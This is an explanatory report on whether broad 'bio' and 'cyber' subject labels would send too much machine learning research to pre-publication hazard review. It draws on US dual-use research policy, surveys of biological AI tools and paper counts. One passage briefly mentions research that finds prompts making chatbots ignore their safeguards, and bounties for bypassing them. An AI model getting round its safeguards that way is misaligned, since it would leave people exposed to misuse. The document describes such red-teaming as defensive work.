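# Would "bio" and "cyber" labels flag too much machine learning research for hazard review?

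## What is a domain trigger, and when is one too broad?

In a pre-publication hazard review, a reviewer checks whether releasing a paper, a piece of code or a trained model could help someone cause serious harm. A domain trigger is a rule that sends a paper to this review because of its subject area. Some proposals for machine learning research would use biology and cybersecurity ("bio" and "cyber") as triggers. A paper on designing proteins or finding software flaws would then go to a reviewer, while a paper on machine translation would not. Such a rule is easy to state and quick to apply, but biology and computer security are large fields in which most work is harmless, so it might delay a lot of ordinary research for the sake of a few dangerous papers.

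### Why a review needs a trigger

Hazard review should happen before publication because a laboratory can always release a withheld result later but cannot take back a released one, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. They recommend that AI companies set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams, use a questionnaire about catastrophic risk before each decision to publish, and store findings in private, time-stamped repositories.

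Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings companies and other groups together to work on AI practice, describes hazard reviews ranging from a checklist for a single researcher to an approval process with several stages and many parties. A review might lead to steps short of a ban, such as delaying a paper until a defence exists, releasing a weaker version of a model first, or sharing the work only with people the authors have vetted. University ethics boards differ in that they protect the people who take part in experiments and usually act before the research starts.

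A trigger is the rule that decides which papers get a careful hazard review, since there are far too many for experts to read them all. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched for worrying biology on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. They screened about 52,000 papers from two years of postings, using a keyword filter followed by a language model. Software can now screen every paper, but people still have to tell it what to look for and judge what it picks out. Partnership on AI warns that a cumbersome review could become a bottleneck or lead researchers to avoid the process. It suggests identifying low-risk work quickly, letting it through, and keeping the careful reading for the rest.

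### Things, outcomes and subjects

A trigger can be a list of specific items. The best-known example is the US list of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the government considers a potentially severe threat to people, animals or plants. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one must register and meet security requirements. *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a question-and-answer document from the US National Institutes of Health, explains that people who work with select agents undergo an FBI risk assessment and that their institutions must guard against accidents and theft. These rules don't cover what scientists write about the agents. A reviewer of papers could still use the list, since applying it takes little more than looking up a name.

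A trigger can instead list outcomes. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) does this for dangerous gain-of-function research, its term for work that makes any biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily or resist treatment. Applying such a list takes judgement because someone has to forecast what an experiment will produce.

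A subject-area trigger needs neither the name of an organism nor a forecast. The title and abstract are usually enough.

Two invented papers show how much these rules can differ. Suppose a laboratory reports a mutation that helps an obscure poultry virus spread between birds. A list of agents would miss the paper because the virus is not on any list, but the outcome list and the "bio" label would both flag it. If a machine learning group predicted the root depth of wheat from its genome, only the "bio" label would flag the paper.

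### The two-part test in US policy

The US government has tried to solve a similar problem with dual-use research, which is legitimate work whose results could also be used for harm. NIH concedes that this category could include much of the life sciences. Because it is so broad, the government defined a subset called dual-use research of concern (DURC), which covers life sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious, widespread harm.

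Even that subset was defined broadly. The US government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) covered research that could be used to harm public health, crops, animals, the environment, materiel or national security. "Life sciences" included ecology, bioinformatics and modelling as well as work with microbes. If officials had applied the definition directly, they would have had to ask what a malicious reader could do with each biology project the government funded.

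They did not apply it directly. A project first had to pass a scope test with two parts, and both had to hold:

1. The project involved at least one of fifteen listed agents and toxins, all of them select agents. The list included the anthrax and plague bacteria, the Ebola and Marburg viruses, both forms of the smallpox virus, highly pathogenic bird flu and botulinum toxin.
2. The project produced, aimed to produce, or could reasonably be expected to produce at least one of seven effects. These were making the agent more harmful; defeating immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural justification; making the agent resist treatment or escape detection; making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread; changing the hosts or tissues it infects; making a host population more susceptible; and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent from the list.

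Officials asked whether a project fitted the definition of DURC only if it met both conditions. If it fitted, they weighed its risks and benefits and drew up a plan to reduce the risks. The plan could include changes to the experiment, added security, or decisions about how and when to communicate the results. If milder measures were not enough, the funding agency could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the work or stop funding it.

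The US government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) required universities and other research institutions to conduct their own reviews, using the same fifteen agents and seven effects. It also stressed that the DURC label was not a judgment against a project and did not generally mean that scientists should abandon or withhold the work.

Because of the second condition, research on a listed agent can go ahead without a DURC review. A study of a new way to deliver an Ebola vaccine, for example, would normally produce none of the seven effects. A "bio" label has no such second condition. The two-part test also would not have covered most of the machine learning papers that a "bio" label would flag, because the final 2014 policy applied only to research that directly involved the agents in unweakened forms. It did not cover in silico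 research, which is done entirely by computer.

This narrow scope was deliberate. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had asked the public whether to widen it to all select agents, all microbes or all life sciences, and whether to add in silico work. OSTP's *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) records eighteen comments on widening the scope. Eleven favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favoured a wider one. Eight warned that a wider scope would harm research, although one institution that already reviewed all its recombinant DNA and high-containment work expected no extra burden. One commenter proposed dropping the list of agents and reviewing anything that produced one of the seven effects, which is close to what the 2026 policy does. The sample is small and self-selected, and most responses to the whole consultation came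 from research institutions that would have to do the reviewing. OSTP said it kept the scope narrow because many institutions had never done this kind of oversight, and it left open adding agents or effects later.

The drawback was that dangerous work could fall outside the test, as the 2014 policy acknowledged. Partnership on AI describes a 2018 case in which a journal published a method for synthesising horsepox, although microbiologists feared that it could help someone bring back smallpox. The list of fifteen included smallpox but not horsepox. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) replaced both policies and widened the scope, and the 2026 policy then replaced that policy.

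### From models to papers

The words "bio" and "cyber" come into AI policy through the safety frameworks published by companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These frameworks describe the dangerous abilities the companies test for and what they will do if a model has them. They group abilities by domain, and biological weapons and cyberattacks are two of the recurring headings. A domain trigger would apply these headings to papers as well as models.

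A safety framework sets a threshold within each domain, such as whether the model gives a person with little training substantial help towards making a biological weapon. A model that knows a great deal of harmless biology does not cross that threshold. A domain trigger for papers uses the domain without the threshold, at least until a reviewer reads the paper. A company also tests only a handful of major models a year and can spend weeks on each, but nobody could do that for every paper with "protein" in the title.

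### Does anyone use one now?

The domain trigger is a proposal, and there seems to be no public example of an AI laboratory, conference or journal that sends papers to hazard review on a domain label alone. The lack of public examples is weak evidence that nobody does this, because companies generally don't publish their internal rules on publication and there are many journals to check.

At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, reviewers and area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, may instead flag a submission for a possible violation of the conference's code of ethics, according to the main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). An ethics committee then comments, and the authors can respond. The committee cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases. Under the code, authors should consider whether someone could use their technology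 to injure or kill, and models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards. But a paper is not flagged just for being about biology. To limit stigma, NeurIPS (2026) also promises in its call for ethics reviewers not to publicly label flagged submissions.

The US government's 2026 policy comes somewhat closer to a domain trigger. It suggests that journal editors consider stricter review for manuscripts that describe potential dangerous gain-of-function research. This is a recommendation, and it depends on the research's outcomes rather than its subject.

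The nearest precedent for a topic trigger at an AI company is Google's review of research on sensitive topics, which had little to do with hazards. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reports that Google told its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before they studied subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* lists more topics from leaked documents that it could not authenticate, including COVID-19, home security, location data, insurance, religion and the oil industry. A list like that protects a company's reputation and legal position. It shows that a topic trigger can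 work in a large laboratory, but also that whoever writes the list can use it for purposes other than safety. Some months later, Google was testing a questionnaire to assess projects for risk. Fudzilla's *Google to change AI ethics procedures* reports that a research executive told staff that most papers would need no extra vetting.

### What "too broad" means

A rule can be both over-inclusive, meaning it catches many cases that do not pose the harm it exists to prevent, and under-inclusive, meaning it misses many cases that do.

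Suppose a primary school wants to keep peanuts away from an allergic pupil. Checking every lunchbox would take all morning, so staff check only those with a sandwich, since peanut butter is the most likely source. The rule is over-inclusive because most sandwiches are cheese or ham. It is also under-inclusive because it misses a child who brings trail mix and no sandwich.

Four measures describe how well the rule works. Sensitivity is the share of peanut lunches that the rule picks out, and missing the trail mix lowers this share. Specificity is the share of peanut-free lunches that the rule leaves alone, and each cheese sandwich it picks out lowers this share. Precision is the share of opened lunchboxes that contain peanuts. The base rate is the share of all lunches in the school that contain peanuts, regardless of the rule. For a domain trigger, hazardous papers correspond to the peanut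 lunches and flagged papers to the opened lunchboxes.

Precision is the measure the staff notice, and it depends heavily on the base rate. If half the children brought peanut butter, the staff would often find peanuts in the sandwiches they opened. If only one child in the school did, most searches would find none, even under a much better rule. High sensitivity doesn't prevent this, since a rule can catch every peanut in the building and still waste nearly all of its searches. A broad rule doesn't guarantee high sensitivity either. A paper on stripping the safeguards from any language model might help a would-be poisoner more than most biology papers do, even if it never mentions biology.

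A rule can also have a chilling effect, which means that researchers drop, alter or never begin legitimate work because of the rule, even though it does not forbid that work. The parent who stops making sandwiches in the school example is reacting this way. This harm does not show up among the flagged papers.

A domain trigger is too broad if a narrower rule would find nearly as many hazardous papers while stopping far fewer harmless ones. It is also too broad if stopping harmless papers and discouraging research does more harm than finding the hazardous papers prevents. Low precision alone does not make a trigger too broad. A school that searches lunchboxes for peanuts may reasonably accept hundreds of searches that find nothing, because each takes ten seconds and a missed peanut could kill. The same rule would be hard to defend if each search took an afternoon, or if families began to leave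 the school over it.

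## Which machine learning papers would "bio" and "cyber" labels catch?

A "bio" label would catch papers on single molecules, whole genomes, hospital patients and epidemics. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) describes researchers building models of living systems at scales from individual proteins to cells and tissues. A "cyber" label would catch similarly varied papers, including ones on detecting malware, finding or repairing software bugs, and fooling machine learning models. In both fields, the hazard of a paper depends on what its model outputs and how much more a malicious reader would have to do to hurt anyone.

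### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction models predict this shape from the order of the amino acids. The best known is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind trained on the measured structures of about 200,000 proteins, according to the US National Academies report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Biologists use the predictions to work out what an unfamiliar protein does or to find where a drug could attach. A predicted shape alone would give a malicious reader little help, because it doesn't show how to make or use the protein.

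Protein design works in the opposite direction. A researcher first decides what a new protein should do, such as bind to one spot on the surface of a virus. RFdiffusion, a model from the University of Washington, generates a shape to fit. A second model, ProteinMPNN, generates an amino acid sequence that should fold into that shape. The researcher discards weak candidates by computer, then makes and tests the rest in a laboratory. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired the committee behind the 2025 report, said the benefits include vaccine designs, antibodies and a faster response to new outbreaks.

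These tools keep getting better. RFdiffusion3, released as open-source software in December 2025, runs about ten times as fast as the previous version, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. General-purpose AI can now do some of this work too. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Anthropic does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model.

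The National Academies committee judged that someone could already use the same tools to redesign a toxin, and that the result might get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The committee expected any harm to stay local, since a toxin does not copy itself and spread between victims. The person would also have to make the protein, test it and find a way to deliver it. Stuart told the National Academies workshop that the designs are "really just generating hypotheses that are on a computer".

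A paper on a protein that blocks a virus and a paper on a more stable toxin could use the same two models and mostly the same code. A reviewer would need to know which protein the authors designed and whether they released a tool that works equally well for any other protein, and couldn't learn either from the "bio" label.

### Genomes

Genome language models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Most take a stretch of DNA and output a score, such as how likely a mutation is to disrupt a gene. Researchers can use these scores to look for the causes of inherited disease. Models that write new DNA are much rarer. CAS, which indexes scientific literature, examined 11,259 documents on AI and genomes and found that 88 (0.78%) used AI to design sequences. Nearly half of the 88 were about gene editing.

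Evo and Evo 2, models from Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute, can write DNA. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* (Merchant, King and colleagues, 2025) compares the process to autocomplete. The user supplies the kind of DNA that normally surrounds genes with a certain function, and the model generates new sequences that are likely to have a related function. Such models can also write a gene so that a chosen species makes the desired amount of a protein, according to *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics*.

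The National Academies committee considered two ways such a model might produce a dangerous virus. The first was changing an existing pathogen to make it more harmful. The committee thought AI tools might predict a few specific features related to this, but that they lacked the data to do it well. The second was designing a virus from scratch, which the committee said no available tool could do. It also knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do so.

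The committee's reasons concerned biology as much as AI. How easily a virus spreads depends on many parts of its genome acting together, and on the host. Learning these effects would take a large set of genomes and laboratory measurements of how each virus behaves. According to the National Academies report, scientists had deposited more than 15 million genomes of the COVID-19 virus in one database, but had measured how well the virus escapes immunity for only a small fraction of them. Protein folding was an easier problem because laboratories had spent decades measuring the shapes that models had to predict.

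The committee concluded that AI tools could not yet be used to design and build a transmissible agent with epidemic or pandemic potential.

Newer evidence has made part of this assessment out of date. In a study published in *Science* in August 2026, the Stanford and Arc Institute researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write the complete genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They started from a well-studied phage with just 11 genes. They made 285 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked, according to CAS. A mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to the original one. Such mixtures could help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

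AI has since designed working phage genomes, so the committee's statement that it had got no further than designing molecules is out of date. The committee's conclusion about epidemic agents is harder to judge. About 94% of the genomes the phage designers built failed, even though the designers had a natural template, a tiny genome and training data from more than two million other phages. The designs closest to natural phages worked nearly half the time, and the models did much worse on designs that were less like them. A virus that spreads between people would be far harder to design. *From prompts to genomes* distinguishes a fluent sequence, which looks like a real genome, from a feasible one, which has to copy itself, package itself and survive in a host. NTI found in spring 2026 that biological models still predicted the effects of mutations in viruses poorly.

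But the gap could narrow. Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that the developers kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data. In a commentary, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that someone could partly undo this precaution by training the model further on such viruses, though nobody knows how easy that would be or how well it would work. According to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, they argued that nobody should use such data to generate the genomes of pathogens that infect people, animals or plants.

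There is a strong case for carefully reviewing papers on models that write whole viral genomes. A "bio" label would flag them, along with the far larger number of papers on models that only score DNA.

### Drugs and poisons

Drug discovery models usually take a description of a chemical compound and predict one of its properties, such as how strongly it will bind to a protein involved in a disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes how researchers use them to screen millions of compounds and pick the few worth testing in a laboratory. Toxicity models similarly estimate whether a compound would poison someone, so that chemists can drop toxic ones early.

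In 2022 Urbina and colleagues, a drug-discovery group, reported using a predictive model to generate new chemicals that it rated as toxic, according to the National Academies report. A model that helps chemists avoid poisons contains information about what makes a compound poisonous, which someone can also use to find poisons.

A label based on domain would treat the group's ordinary work and its warning alike, because they shared a subject and a technique. Flagging every toxicity paper would catch the hazardous use but would also send a great deal of medical safety research to review, including papers on whether a new painkiller damages the liver. A narrow reading of "bio" might also miss the case, because the hazard was chemical.

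To turn a prediction of toxicity into a weapon, someone would still have to find a way to make the compound, obtain the ingredients, survive handling it and deliver it. The National Academies committee added that a useful molecule has to meet many requirements at once, such as being possible to make and able to get past the body's barriers, and that AI models could not yet satisfy an arbitrary number of them. But it considered a toxic chemical much easier to design than a transmissible agent.

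### Patients and epidemics

Much medical machine learning has nothing to do with pathogens or poisons. A model might give a likely diagnosis from a chest scan or estimate the chance of a second heart attack from a patient's records. Some of this work is about cells. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, mentions a 2025 model that produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave and pointed to a possible treatment.

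A literal "bio" label would flag papers on reading mammograms because they are about biology, though a hazard reviewer would almost never find help with weapons in them. Medical models can leak private records or miss tumours in some groups of patients, but ethics boards and medical regulators deal with those harms.

Concerns about epidemic simulations are harder to dismiss. One kind, the agent-based model, follows each person in a simulated population through the day and forecasts who infects whom, given the properties of a disease and measures such as closing schools. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory built one called EpiCast, and officials used such models during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sara Del Valle, a Los Alamos researcher, told the National Academies workshop that these models can trace the routes a disease takes and show how public health measures might fail. An attacker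 might want to know both. She added that most journals require authors to release the model or code with the results.

An outbreak simulation might help an attacker plan a release, but the attacker would still need a pathogen. The few papers that deserve concern are therefore probably those that search for the most damaging way to start an outbreak, though a paper on when to open vaccination clinics could use the same code.

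### From a file to a weapon

Each of these models outputs a file or a number. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works or is dangerous.

The US applies most of its controls at that later stage. A policy from November 2026 requires everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check the customer and the sequence. The government's 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research applies when scientists plan to create or modify an agent that came out of computational work. According to the Congressional Research Service, it does not prohibit the computational work unless that work involves an entity of concern, such as certain foreign countries. A "bio" trigger for machine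 learning papers would therefore apply earlier than most government controls, when the danger is more speculative.

How much protection the laboratory stage gives is disputed. NTI describes a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant help with hands-on laboratory work. Another study found that AI greatly helped people with biology tasks on a computer. Today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, and automated laboratories may eventually do some of the work that novices find hard. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have already used GPT-5 to design and run 36,000 experiments, but experts told NTI that automated laboratories can perform only particular procedures.

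*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) reports a similar split over specialised biological tools. Some researchers think current tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk, while others think it highly likely that AI will make biological or chemical weapons easier to develop. Which view is right depends on whether a would-be attacker mainly lacks a good design or the laboratory skill to make it. If skill is the obstacle, few computational papers are hazardous today, but the designs in those same papers will become more dangerous if machines take over the laboratory work.

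### Sorting biological tools by risk

A label would be less blunt if someone had already sorted the work beneath it. The most systematic attempt is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced in 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, sets out how it worked. The team defined eight categories of tool:

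- viral vector design (viruses that carry genes into cells)
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of pathogen properties
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- prediction of how hosts and pathogens interact
- experimental design, simulation and automation

The team found 1,131 tools in these categories and fully assessed 57 of the most advanced, scoring each on the abilities that would matter for misuse and on how mature and available it was. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), gives the total as 1,107, but the number assessed is the same.

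RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* placed 13 of the 57 tools in its top class, "Red", and 15 in "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several Red tools had functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

Even among advanced tools in categories chosen for their relevance to biosecurity, about half raised no immediate concern and fewer than a quarter reached the top class. The top-class share is probably much lower among all biological machine learning papers, because the eight categories leave out most medical imaging, patient records, crop science and ecology, which a "bio" label would include. The 13 Red tools make up about 1% of the 1,131 that the team found, but the true share could be higher because nobody scored the other 1,074. These figures also count tools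 rather than papers, and one tool can lead to hundreds of papers by people who merely use it.

The index gives some support to the case for acting before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that 61.5% of the top-class tools (eight of the 13) were fully open source. It also cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the index team found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how easily people could get it, which suggests that developers were not holding back the riskier tools.

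A reviewer could not use the index as a list, however, because it does not name the 57 tools, as *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, points out. Withholding the names avoids advertising the dangerous tools, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. The index also covers only one point in time. RAND is building a successor that will use a language model to read technical descriptions of new tools and pass the worrying ones to experts.

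### Detecting attacks, protecting data and fooling models

No comparable index of cybersecurity papers appears to exist, so the "cyber" label has to be judged by the kinds of work it covers.

A lot of that work is plainly defensive. A malware detector predicts whether a file is malicious, or whether a program is, based on a record of what it does when it runs. An intrusion detector flags suspicious activity in network traffic or login records, such as someone using an accountant's password at three in the morning to copy an entire database. An attacker could test malware against a published detector and adjust the malware until it was no longer detected. But the attacker would already need working malware and a way into the victim's network, and most companies run several defences that a single paper would not reveal.

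Some cryptography researchers train models to look for weaknesses in encryption, and a paper showing how to break a widely used system would be a serious hazard. Others use cryptography to make machine learning more private. For example, five hospitals might want to train a model to spot a rare cancer without showing one another their patients' records. Both the "bio" and "cyber" labels would catch a paper on how to do this with encrypted data, even though it wouldn't help anyone poison people or hack computers.

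Research on attacking machine learning models looks more dangerous because its result is an attack. The researcher searches for an input that makes a trained model go wrong, such as a sticker that causes a car's camera to misread a road sign or a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. Such a paper can help people misuse a model, but it can also be the developer's only way to learn that a safeguard doesn't work. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to people who try to find a universal way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. A trigger that discouraged this research would weaken one of the defences against the misuse it was meant to prevent.

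### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Automated bug finding locates possible flaws in a program and often produces an input that makes the program fail. Program repair takes a faulty program, usually with a test that it fails, and produces a corrected version. The two depend on much the same research, although bug finding sounds like a tool for attackers and program repair sounds like a tool for defenders.

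A photo app might reserve memory for a 100-character caption but never check the caption's length. A 5,000-character caption would then spill into memory that the app uses for something else, and the app would crash. A bug finder has to discover that long captions cause this problem, and a repair tool needs the same information before it can fix anything. The repair tool must then find the faulty line, add a length check, and test that the app no longer crashes on the long caption and still handles ordinary ones. An attacker would start from the same long-caption file that the defender uses as a test.

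Even publishing only the repair often reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and see what changed. People who have not yet installed the update are then exposed.

Exploiting a flaw takes more work than finding it. Most crashes are only a nuisance, and an attacker has to do more to turn one into control of somebody's computer. Papers that automate this work are closer to harm than papers on finding bugs, but defenders have uses for them too. A company with 3,000 open bug reports needs to know which twenty an intruder could use, and a working exploit is the most convincing evidence. Governments also had difficulty separating attack from defense when they tried to write export controls for intrusion software.

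It matters more whether a paper describes a general method or a specific flaw that nobody has fixed. Security researchers who find a specific flaw customarily tell the software's maker privately and give it time to release an update before they publish. That works because most software can be updated. NTI notes that biological vulnerabilities are drastically harder to patch. A short delay can therefore remove much of the danger from a paper about one software bug, but it would do little to reduce the danger from a paper about a weakness in the human immune system.

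### How capable AI has become at hacking

The hazard of a security paper also depends on what AI can do with its contents, which changed a great deal in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the existing tests for finding software vulnerabilities. It also found flaws in real programs that the software's makers didn't know about, called "zero-day" flaws. Anthropic gave the model only to vetted security partners, though reports of unauthorised access appeared within days, according to NTI. The White House called on the company not to release it more widely.

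Given abilities like these, a paper that describes one ordinary bug probably matters less than it used to, because an attacker with a strong model might find the bug anyway. Papers that make models better at finding and exploiting flaws probably matter more, since readers could apply the method to thousands of programs at once without a laboratory or years of training.

The most consequential papers may not look like security papers. To find a flaw in software, a model has to read a large program, guess how it could fail and test the guess, and it can learn to do all of this from ordinary programming. A paper on training better coding assistants might therefore help attackers more than almost any paper on malware detection, but if its title and abstract don't mention security, a "cyber" label would flag only the malware detection paper.

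## How many papers would be flagged, and how many would matter?

A label that covers a whole field will flag many papers. Whether that wastes reviewers' time depends on how many of those papers are hazardous, and nobody seems to have counted the hazardous ones in machine learning. Invented numbers can show how the arithmetic works, and real counts of papers, preprints and research projects narrow the range somewhat.

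### The arithmetic

Suppose machine learning researchers write 10,000 papers in a year, 1,000 of them about biology, and 5 of those 1,000 are hazardous. A "bio" label flags all 1,000, so reviewers read 200 papers for every hazardous one. If 50 of the biology papers were hazardous, reviewers would read 20 for every hazardous one.

The general formula for precision is:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

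The numerator is the share of all papers that are hazardous and flagged by the trigger. The denominator is the share of all papers that the trigger flags, whether hazardous or harmless.

We can apply the formula to the first case if we assume for now that no paper outside biology is hazardous. The base rate is then 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%, and the label's sensitivity is 100%. Its specificity is about 90%, because it does not flag 9,000 of the 9,995 harmless papers. Precision is therefore 0.0005 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.0995) = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

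Harmless papers outnumber hazardous ones by about 2,000 to 1 in this example, so even with a specificity of 90%, the trigger flags 995 harmless papers along with the five hazardous ones. A trigger that caught the same five with a specificity of 99% would flag about 100 harmless papers, and its precision would be about 1 in 21.

If another five hazardous papers have nothing to do with biology, the label misses them and its sensitivity falls to 50%. Its precision stays at 1 in 200, because reviewers still read the same 1,000 papers and find the same five. The precision of a label that flags everything in a field is the base rate of hazardous papers in that field, so reviewers cannot tell from their own results how much the label misses.

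The share of papers a label flags also limits how much it can help. Reviewers who picked papers at random from the original 10,000 would find a hazardous one about every 2,000 papers. A label that flags a tenth of all papers can improve that rate by a factor of ten at most, and only if it catches every hazardous paper. A larger improvement requires a trigger that flags fewer papers.

The 5 and the 50 are made up, and the true base rate is unknown. A quick check would not reveal it, because if 1 in 200 biology papers were hazardous, someone who read 100 at random would have a 61% chance of finding none.

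### How many security papers in a year?

The number of papers is easier to estimate than the number of hazards. Many machine learning researchers post their work on arXiv, a public server for papers that may not have been peer reviewed. Authors choose a main subject for each paper and can list others.

The server's listing for cryptography and security, *Authors and titles for 2025*, has 7,924 entries, many of which have nothing to do with machine learning. Of the first 50, 5 also list machine learning as a subject, and 20 list either machine learning or artificial intelligence. In the first 50 entries of *Authors and titles for November 2025* (2025), the same counts are 12 and 26. The two samples together give 17 machine learning papers in 100 if only the machine learning label counts, and 46 in 100 if either label does.

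A "cyber" label would flag about 1,350 to 3,650 machine learning papers a year on this one server (7,924 multiplied by these shares).

The estimate is rough. The 100 entries come from the start of two months and are not a random sample, and even with a random sample of that size, the 46% could be off by ten percentage points in either direction. The subject lists also miss some machine learning papers. CryptoMoE, a method for running a language model on private data, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 but lists only security as a subject. The total of 7,924 may also leave out security papers whose main subject is something else, since all of the first 50 entries have security as their main subject.

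A label based on the server's own subject categories would also pick up some papers that seem out of place. The security listings include papers on detecting leaks by sound and on blockchain in Islamic finance. Neither is listed under machine learning, but they show how loosely authors use the security category.

### How many biology papers?

*Article statistics for 2025* lists 3,229 articles with quantitative biology as their main subject and 1,854 cross-lists, which belong mainly to another subject but also appear under biology. The total of 5,083 includes 2,387 from the first half of the year and 2,696 from the second.

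These figures do not separate out machine learning. If its share were the same as in security, a "bio" label would flag about 860 to 2,340 papers a year. This is a guess, and the true share could be quite different.

The estimate also assumes a fairly narrow version of the label. A literal "bio" label would include papers on medical imaging, but these may list computer vision as their subject and not appear under quantitative biology. Biologists who use machine learning also post on bioRxiv, which has many more biology papers than arXiv.

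Together, the two labels would flag about 2,200 to 6,000 papers a year, or 9 to 24 every working day. This total counts papers with both labels twice, though there are probably few of them.

*Authors and titles for recent submissions* (2025) shows 1,540 entries under machine learning for one week in late May. At that pace there would be about 80,000 a year, although one spring week may not be typical. The lower estimate of 2,200, which counts only papers that list machine learning itself, would be about 3% of them. The labels would therefore flag only a small share of the field, but they would flag nearly everything written by researchers who work on proteins or malware.

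### Conferences

A conference would face the same problem all at once, after its submission deadline. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). They grew by about 18% a year.

If 3% of the 2025 submissions fell under one of the labels, the organisers would have had about 600 papers to send to hazard review. At 10%, the share in the invented example, they would have had about 2,160. NeurIPS reports that it had 641 ethics reviewers that year, and they already had other ethical problems to review.

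The conference accepted 5,290 papers, about a quarter of those submitted. A conference could cut the number of hazard reviews by roughly three quarters if it reviewed only the papers it was about to accept. But many authors post their papers online well before a conference decides on them.

### The wording of the label

All of these estimates depend on what counts as "bio" or "cyber". For example, in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) tested three increasingly broad word lists for removing risky papers from language model training data. On a collection of papers about coronaviruses, the shortest list removed 0.46% of the papers, while the longest, which combined all the terms, removed 70.40%.

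The collection is an extreme case, since every paper in it concerns a family of viruses that includes a pandemic pathogen. In a general collection of machine learning papers, even the longest word list would remove a much smaller share. But if the policy is only to "flag biology papers", someone still has to write the list, and that person may have more influence over the number of reviews than whoever wrote the policy.

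### A screen of 52,713 preprints

The study by Sharma and colleagues is the largest attempt to find out how much worrying biology appears in public. It covers biology in general rather than machine learning, but it is the closest thing available to a measured base rate for a "bio" label.

A word filter first searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. It looked for the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons, along with some technical and policy terms, and kept 2,361, or 4.5%.

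The researchers took the newest 1,000 of these and gave the titles and abstracts to GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. The model scored each preprint from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine were signs of DURC, three concerned pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and five concerned practical detail that could help someone obtain, make or use a dangerous agent. The model scored each preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. A preprint counted as flagged if its average score on any criterion was 3 or more.

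The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints. Of these, 114 reached the threshold on at least one DURC criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a practical-detail criterion. Many fell into more than one group, and 13 fell into all three.

If the newest 1,000 preprints were typical of the 2,361 that passed the word filter, the model would have flagged about 548 of those 2,361, or about 1% of all 52,713 preprints in the collection. It would have flagged about 269 of the 548, or about 0.5% of the collection, on DURC criteria.

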